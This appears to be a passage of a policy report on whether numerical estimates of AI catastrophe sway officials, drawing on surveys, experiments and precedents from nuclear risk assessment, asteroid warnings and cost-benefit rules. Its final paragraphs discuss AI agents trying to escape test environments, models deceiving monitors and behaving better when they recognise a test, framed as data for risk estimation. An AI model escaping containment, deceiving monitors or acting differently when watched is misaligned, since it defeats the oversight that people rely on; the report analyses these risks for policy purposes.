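A tenfold difference in risk should matter most to officials when they decide how much to spend on reducing it. Toma and Bell (2022) studied a similar judgement in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. In 2021 they asked 191 federal employees from 22 US agencies for the highest cost at which they would fund various hypothetical programmes. They randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long the benefits lasted, and whether it improved the outcome the agency ultimately cared about or only an intermediate one.

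An official who valued a programme in strict proportion to its effect would have an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1 percent larger effect raises the valuation by 1 percent. The employees' elasticity was 0.33. If it is constant, then

value is proportional to effect^0.33

The employees would value a programme with ten times the effect about 2.1 times (10^0.33) as much. They responded most to how long the benefits lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58, and much less to how many people the programme reached, with an elasticity of 0.24. Reaching ten times as many people would raise their valuation by only about 70 percent.

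Toma and Bell then tested two aids. One showed two programmes side by side on a screen. The other was a calculator that converted a programme's total cost into a cost per person per year, using only figures the employees already had.

| Presentation | Elasticity | Value of a programme with ten times the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the cost calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
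| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |
| Strictly proportional | 1 | 10 times as much |

The last column assumes that each elasticity stays constant over a tenfold range. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences' summary of the study, describes the baseline as a 33 percent rise in value when the effect doubles. With a constant elasticity, the rise would be closer to 26 percent.

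Some of the insensitivity may be reasonable, since an official may value having a programme at all, for political or career reasons, whatever its size. But preferences can't explain all of it, because neither aid gave employees a reason to want something different. Toma and Bell conclude that much of the insensitivity comes from the difficulty of combining several facts into one valuation. Employees who felt surer of their answers were also more sensitive to the size of the effect. When the researchers asked about obstacles to using evidence, one of the most common answers was uncertainty about how to act on it.

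The programmes were imaginary, and none concerned a small chance of disaster. Only 13 percent of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been more comfortable with figures than their colleagues. Still, the results suggest how to present a risk estimate. An official given only a 10 percent chance of extinction has nothing to compare it with. The British risk register comes closer to the side-by-side screen, although RAND's objection to ranking such different dangers on one scale still applies. A cost per death prevented, calculated from the influenza forecast, would serve the same purpose as the calculator.

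### Who provides the evidence

An official who receives an estimate also learns who produced it. In *Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (2022), the political scientist Nathan Lee gave state and local policymakers across the United States established research findings on three policy debates. He chose debates in which one party or the other would find the evidence unwelcome. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome.

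This is encouraging for people who want officials to listen to experts, but Lee used findings that experts largely agreed on. A legislator who asks experts how likely an AI catastrophe is can hear 1 in 10 million from one and 50 percent from another, and could move towards the view of whichever expert seems more credible.

A credible source can influence officials more than a large difference in the numbers. For *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and asked policymakers to choose between programmes to raise school enrolment. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, which is more than the whole effect of most programmes. They would accept one 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their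 own country. If officials treat AI risk in the same way, a warning from an adviser they know could influence them more than a survey of thousands of researchers.

### Estimates of AI risk

The closest thing to an experiment on AI risk estimates is a survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. A physicist then presented counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 gave their estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after.

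*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

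Participants who were new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Most members of Congress are probably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, which would make them easier to persuade, whether or not the argument is sound.

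The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise may reflect pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered only before the talk. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would shrink from 6.4 points to about 4.4. The audience was also self-selected, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Higher estimates therefore had little room to change people's conclusions, and that share rose only to 96 percent.

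A survey of national security professionals bears more directly on whether numbers affect decisions, though it wasn't an experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and people still in government (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems.

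The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million or more people by 2050. Sixty-one percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

If the same people answered both questions with the same catastrophe in mind, at least 61 − 40 = 21 percent of them gave a probability below 5 percent and still considered it too high. The highest probability they would accept must therefore have been below 5 percent. For these people, a tenfold fall in the estimate, say from 4 to 0.4 percent, could in principle make the risk acceptable.

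However, respondents can state a limit in a survey without acting on it. The majority who thought the risk had reached their limit did not resign or publicly call for a halt as a group, and the institute notes that strong support for compulsory regulation in anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it. Respondents may also have chosen a limit to fit a view they already held, setting it below any estimate if they disliked the AI race or above if they favoured it.

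### The missing experiment

A better study would give officials randomly assigned probabilities and then observe a real decision. Researchers have already done this with other kinds of evidence. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer wrote briefings on 16 real bills and presented four, picked at random, to each of about 75 legislators in a Southern state. This let him see how information changed a legislator's position. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort et al., reports experiments with Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

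For AI, the researchers could send state legislators a one-page brief on a bill that requires outside testing of frontier models. The briefs would differ in only one sentence. Some offices would read that a forecasting panel put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and others that a panel put it at 3 percent. Both are real medians from the 2022 tournament, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent a figure, and they could send both to every office afterwards. A third group would get a brief with no probability, and a fourth would read about the Hugging Face breach instead. The researchers would then record which legislators cosponsored the bill.

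The two medians come from superforecasters and AI experts, respectively. If the brief named these groups, legislators might respond to the source instead of the number, so the brief would have to describe both panels in the same neutral words. A legislator who received the lower figure could also hear the higher one from a colleague. Assigning all legislators in a state to the same experimental group would reduce this problem, but the results would be much less precise because there are only 50 states, compared with 7,300 offices.

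The main obstacle to running such an experiment in Congress is the small number of offices. Suppose 10 percent of offices would cosponsor a bill after seeing the lower probability and 15 percent after seeing the higher one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 680 offices in each group. Congress has only 535 members, so a researcher who split them into two groups could reliably detect only a gap of at least eight or nine points. Many members have also already seen a 10 percent estimate of AI risk in the news.

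State legislatures, which passed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, have enough members for such an experiment. Officials in the executive branch, who imposed the export controls on Fable 5 within days, are harder to study. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the survey's launch event that national security professionals had been very difficult to reach in the past. There are also far fewer people who can order a company to withdraw a model than even one group in the experiment would need.

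## Fields where probabilities already bind regulators

In some other fields, officials already follow rules that set out what to do at a given probability. US nuclear regulators check power plants' requests against numerical limits on meltdown risk. An international network of observatories warns governments when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth passes 1 percent. US agencies use probabilities to work out whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

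### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

Most nuclear plants have never had a meltdown, so engineers can't estimate a plant's risk by counting past meltdowns. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into steps that happen more often than meltdowns do. One of its main tools is the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works.

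Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years on average. Its emergency generators fail 1 time in 100. When they do, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails 1 time in 20.

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Core is safe | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| Fail | Works | Core is safe | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 |
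| Fail | Fails | Core is damaged | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 |

This route to core damage has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year. A full assessment adds up the frequencies from many such trees to get the plant's core damage frequency. The probability for each branch comes from a fault tree, which traces how broken parts or an operator's mistake could disable a system. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) illustrates the unit with 100 reactors that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year. If they all run for ten years, one damaged core is expected.

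The calculation has to use the pump's failure rate when the generators have already failed. If a flood could disable both, the pump might fail in half of those cases, and the frequency of core damage would rise tenfold, to 1 in 2,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and early assessments handled it badly.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Around 1970, experiments suggested that reactors' emergency cooling systems might not work in some accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried unsuccessfully to keep the results from the public and Congress. During the controversy, Senator John Pastore asked the commission for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led the work, which took three years and cost $3 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulatory role, published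 it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, some officials wanted the project to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The executive summary presented very low probabilities with much more confidence than the data justified. After critics attacked it, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The committee blamed poor data, faulty statistics and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told its staff not to use the results uncritically. A senior official later recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff".

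Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. The study had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Two official inquiries called for more work on accident probabilities, and one of them criticised the NRC for being slow to use the methods it already had.

A single accident was weak evidence about whether Rasmussen's probabilities were right, but it supported his list of the ways a reactor could fail, which regulators had neglected in favour of larger, more dramatic pipe breaks. Officials began using the numbers again because the accident had shown that his method could find real dangers.

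### Goals, benchmarks and licence changes

The inquiries also wanted the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a first proposal, made by the agency's advisory committee in 1980 and based partly on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two.

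The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986, after trying out a set from 1983. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. A matching goal covers cancer. These goals are hard to apply directly, so NRC staff mostly use a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year.

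In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that the figures in the safety goals were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) told the commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced the guidelines for backfits, which are improvements the NRC orders at existing plants. When a backfit goes beyond what adequate protection requires, the NRC must show that the increase in safety would be substantial and would justify the cost. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly counts as substantial.

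Probabilities have a more direct effect when a plant asks to change the terms of its licence, for example to keep a backup system out of service for longer. Guidance from the NRC divides requests by how much they would add to the core damage frequency:

| Increase per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, normally without asking for the plant's total |
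| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A request that adds 1 in 200,000 to the estimated risk can proceed to review, while one that adds 1 in 20,000 normally can't. A tenfold difference in the estimate can therefore change the decision, which is rare for estimates of AI risk. The NRC keeps some discretion. It calls the boundaries "indicative values only" and also checks that a change preserves safety margins and several independent layers of protection. One reason is that the models can't explicitly include some factors, such as how well a company manages its plant.

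In March 2026 the NRC gave probabilities a larger role in Part 53, an optional licensing route for new commercial reactors. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), probabilistic risk assessment is central to emergency planning, security planning and the classification of safety equipment under the new rule. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for never clearly defining "safe enough". Fifty years after Rasmussen's study, the NRC has an accepted way to calculate risk but is still reluctant to write an acceptable level of risk into law.

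### The 1 percent rule for asteroids

Space agencies and observatories agreed on thresholds for asteroids before they had one to apply them to. They work through two groups set up with the United Nations' support, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. The thresholds depend on the asteroid's size and how soon it might arrive, as well as on the probability:

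- At a 1 percent chance of impact, the network notifies governments about any asteroid larger than about 10 metres.
- At 1 percent, space agencies start considering missions to deflect it, if it is larger than about 50 metres and could arrive within 50 years.
- At 10 percent, countries in its path should start preparing on the ground, if it is larger than about 20 metres and could arrive within 20 years.

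A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It appeared to be 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. When the probability rose above 1 percent in late January 2025, the network issued its first notification under the rule, and the UN's space office forwarded the warning to member states. The planning group discussed the asteroid in Vienna and decided to keep watching it before recommending a mission. Large telescopes tracked it, and astronomers obtained emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size.

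NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Six days later it was 0.004 percent, and the alert was over. A rise followed by a collapse is normal. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid might be on the day, and roughly

probability of impact ≈ width of Earth ÷ length of the strip

if every position in the strip is equally likely. As observations shorten the strip from 100 Earth widths to 32, the probability rises from 1 to about 3 percent. It keeps rising for as long as Earth stays inside, then falls to almost nothing once Earth is outside.

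If the peak probability had been ten times lower, nobody would have sent the notification. No accident had occurred and no company stood to gain, so this case meets all four tests of influence more clearly than any example from AI policy. However, the rule isn't legally binding, and the response it calls for at 1 percent is very small. About 99 in 100 alerts sent at exactly 1 percent will be false alarms, which governments can tolerate if the response is some telescope time and a few meetings. They would be much less likely to accept the same threshold if crossing it halted an industry.

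### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Presidential orders going back to 1981 require US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. The benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents. Because some of that harm might not have happened even without the rule, an agency needs to know how much the rule would reduce the probability of harm before it can put a value on that benefit.

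Suppose a rule on frontier AI would lower the chance that everyone in the United States dies in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 340 million people and a value of $13 million for each death prevented,

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $13,000,000 = $4.42 trillion

The rule averts 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $4.4 trillion. Agencies use slightly different values for each death averted. The Department of Transportation's guidance uses $13.7 million in 2024 prices, which would raise the total to about $4.7 trillion.

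Economists derive these values from choices about small risks. If workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,300, 10,000 of them together receive $13 million for one expected death. The method doesn't work for much larger risks. It would value the certain death of everyone in the country at $4,420 trillion, which nobody could pay to prevent it because that is about 150 times what the US economy produces in a year.

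The result is proportional to the reduction in risk, which is the input that people dispute most:

| Reduction in everyone's risk | Expected deaths averted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| 0.01 points | 34,000 | $440 billion |
| 0.001 points | 3,400 | $44 billion |
| 0.0001 points | 340 | $4.4 billion |

A rule that costs $10 billion would be worthwhile in the first three rows. It breaks even at a reduction of about 0.00023 percentage points, or 1 in 440,000. The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even calculations like this for counterterrorism rules when it couldn't estimate how often attacks would happen. It calculated how many attacks a rule would need to prevent to pay for itself and left readers to judge whether that was plausible.

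For extinction, the break-even point is so low that almost any rule could pass. The same arithmetic can justify the opposite policy. If a pause in AI development delayed medical advances that would have saved 340,000 Americans, the loss would cancel the benefit in the first row. The calculation also requires the share of the risk that a particular rule would remove, which extinction surveys don't supply. A rule that removes a fiftieth of a 5 percent risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. If the rule only drives developers to another country, it might not lower the risk at all.

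Courts also give agencies reason to be careful. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen, because the government hadn't shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wasn't significant, but a reasonable person might well think one in a thousand was. The government needed evidence of significant risk, though not scientific certainty. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, partly because of flaws in how the agency had weighed costs and benefits.

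An agency that defended an AI rule with a $4.4 trillion benefit would have to explain where its 0.1 percentage points came from. Opponents could cite the superforecasters against the AI experts, or cite RAND's decision not to focus on probabilities for AI. Agencies can also abandon a calculation that has much better support. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency cited uncertainty when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, despite decades of studies on how air pollution affects health.

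### Four conditions

Probabilities influence decisions in these fields because people agreed in advance how to calculate them and how to act on the results. These arrangements have four parts, although some are much stronger than others.

| | Agreed method | Data to check it | Who must respond | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Probabilistic risk assessment | Failure records for parts, but few meltdowns | The NRC | Limits on added core damage frequency |
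| Asteroids | Orbit calculations | New observations within days | The warning network and space agencies | 1 percent, then 10 percent |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Standard values for deaths and injuries | Good for road accidents, poor for rare disasters | The agency proposing the rule | Benefits that justify the costs |

AI policy has parts of this arrangement. For example, the EU's AI Office can act on a company's risk report, but the Code of Practice lets companies define their own risk tiers and sets no maximum probability.

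A trigger is also hard to use without an agreed method for estimating the probability. At the asteroid's peak, NASA's estimate was 3.1 percent and the European Space Agency's was 2.8 percent, both clearly above the threshold. A 1 percent trigger for extinction from AI by 2100 would have been met by the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament (3 percent) but not by that of the superforecasters (0.38 percent). Legislators would first have to decide whose estimate counted.

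### Proposals for AI

Several research groups have tried to develop the missing method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook that guides assessors from an AI system's capabilities and knowledge, through the steps that could lead to harm, to an estimate of likelihood and severity. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions. They choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there isn't enough data for exact probabilities.

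Bands this wide are precise enough for many rules. The NRC's limits on licence changes, for example, are a factor of ten apart. But choosing a band takes judgement, and two assessors who disagree about AI in general may fill in the same workbook very differently.

Insurance methods could also make estimates of AI risk more rigorous. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that independent underwriters estimate the cost of each and its probability in a given year. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss. They expect the process to reveal dangers nobody had considered and to reduce excessive pessimism, because implausible chains of events are easier to spot in a detailed story.

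The proposal's precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme, in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the government specifies the attack and asks what it would cost, but not how likely it is. Congress created the programme because many insurers had stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and the government still shares the largest losses.

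Underwriters would have a good reason to estimate the risk of a $1 billion AI-assisted cyberattack accurately, since their company would lose money if the estimate was too low. They wouldn't have that incentive when estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for AI systems already in use. Software would watch how a system behaves, infer how much of the risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model, and adjust them to keep the total within a limit B:

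risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from model ≤ B

The method provably stays within the budget under stated assumptions. But someone else has to supply B and a scale for comparing different harms, and politicians disagree about both.

A limit on AI risk could be modeled on the nuclear safety goals. About 200,000 Americans die in accidents each year, or roughly 6 in 10,000 people. If AI could add no more than 0.1 percent to that, the limit would be about 200 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.7 million of an event that killed everyone. A 5 percent risk over a century, spread evenly, is nearly 900 times that limit. The superforecasters' estimate is about 80 times the limit, and Andrew Ng's hypothetical 1 in 10 million over a century is far below it.

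Under this limit, the AI experts and the superforecasters would reach the same verdict despite their disagreement, so the choice of limit matters at least as much as the forecast. The NRC's goal is an imperfect model for AI, though, because it protects people who live near a single plant, and the country can get electricity in other ways. Supporters of AI would argue that its benefits justify a higher limit, and opponents would argue that no company should be allowed any risk of killing everyone.

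### The missing failure data

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that AI has no record of the failures that matter. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can assess a power network by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that no assessor anticipated. Carpenter and colleagues argue further that a probability is attached to an event on a list of possible events, and that nobody can write the full list for frontier AI.

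Rasmussen's team didn't have data on meltdowns either. The NRC acknowledged in 1984 that it couldn't check estimates of core damage directly, because such accidents were too rare. A 1990 study of five US plants put the chance of a core melting at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The worldwide rate has been higher, with major meltdowns at five commercial power reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. None of the reactors that melted was in the study, and three were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power for all three. An average over separate reactors doesn't show a common-cause failure on that scale.

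The nuclear case shows that regulators can use a probability they can't fully verify, as long as they have data on the steps that lead to an accident. AI companies could collect some of this data by recording how often agents try to leave a test environment, how often monitors miss an attempt, and how long people take to stop one. An event tree could combine those measurements into an estimate for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and each new incident would help correct the estimate.

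The steps would be far less independent than the failures of a generator and a pump. A model clever enough to deceive one monitor would probably deceive a second, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The data would also go out of date quickly. A reactor can run for 60 years on much the same equipment, so its operators can add each year's failures to the record. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a low escape rate for the last model may be a poor guide to how often a more capable one would escape.
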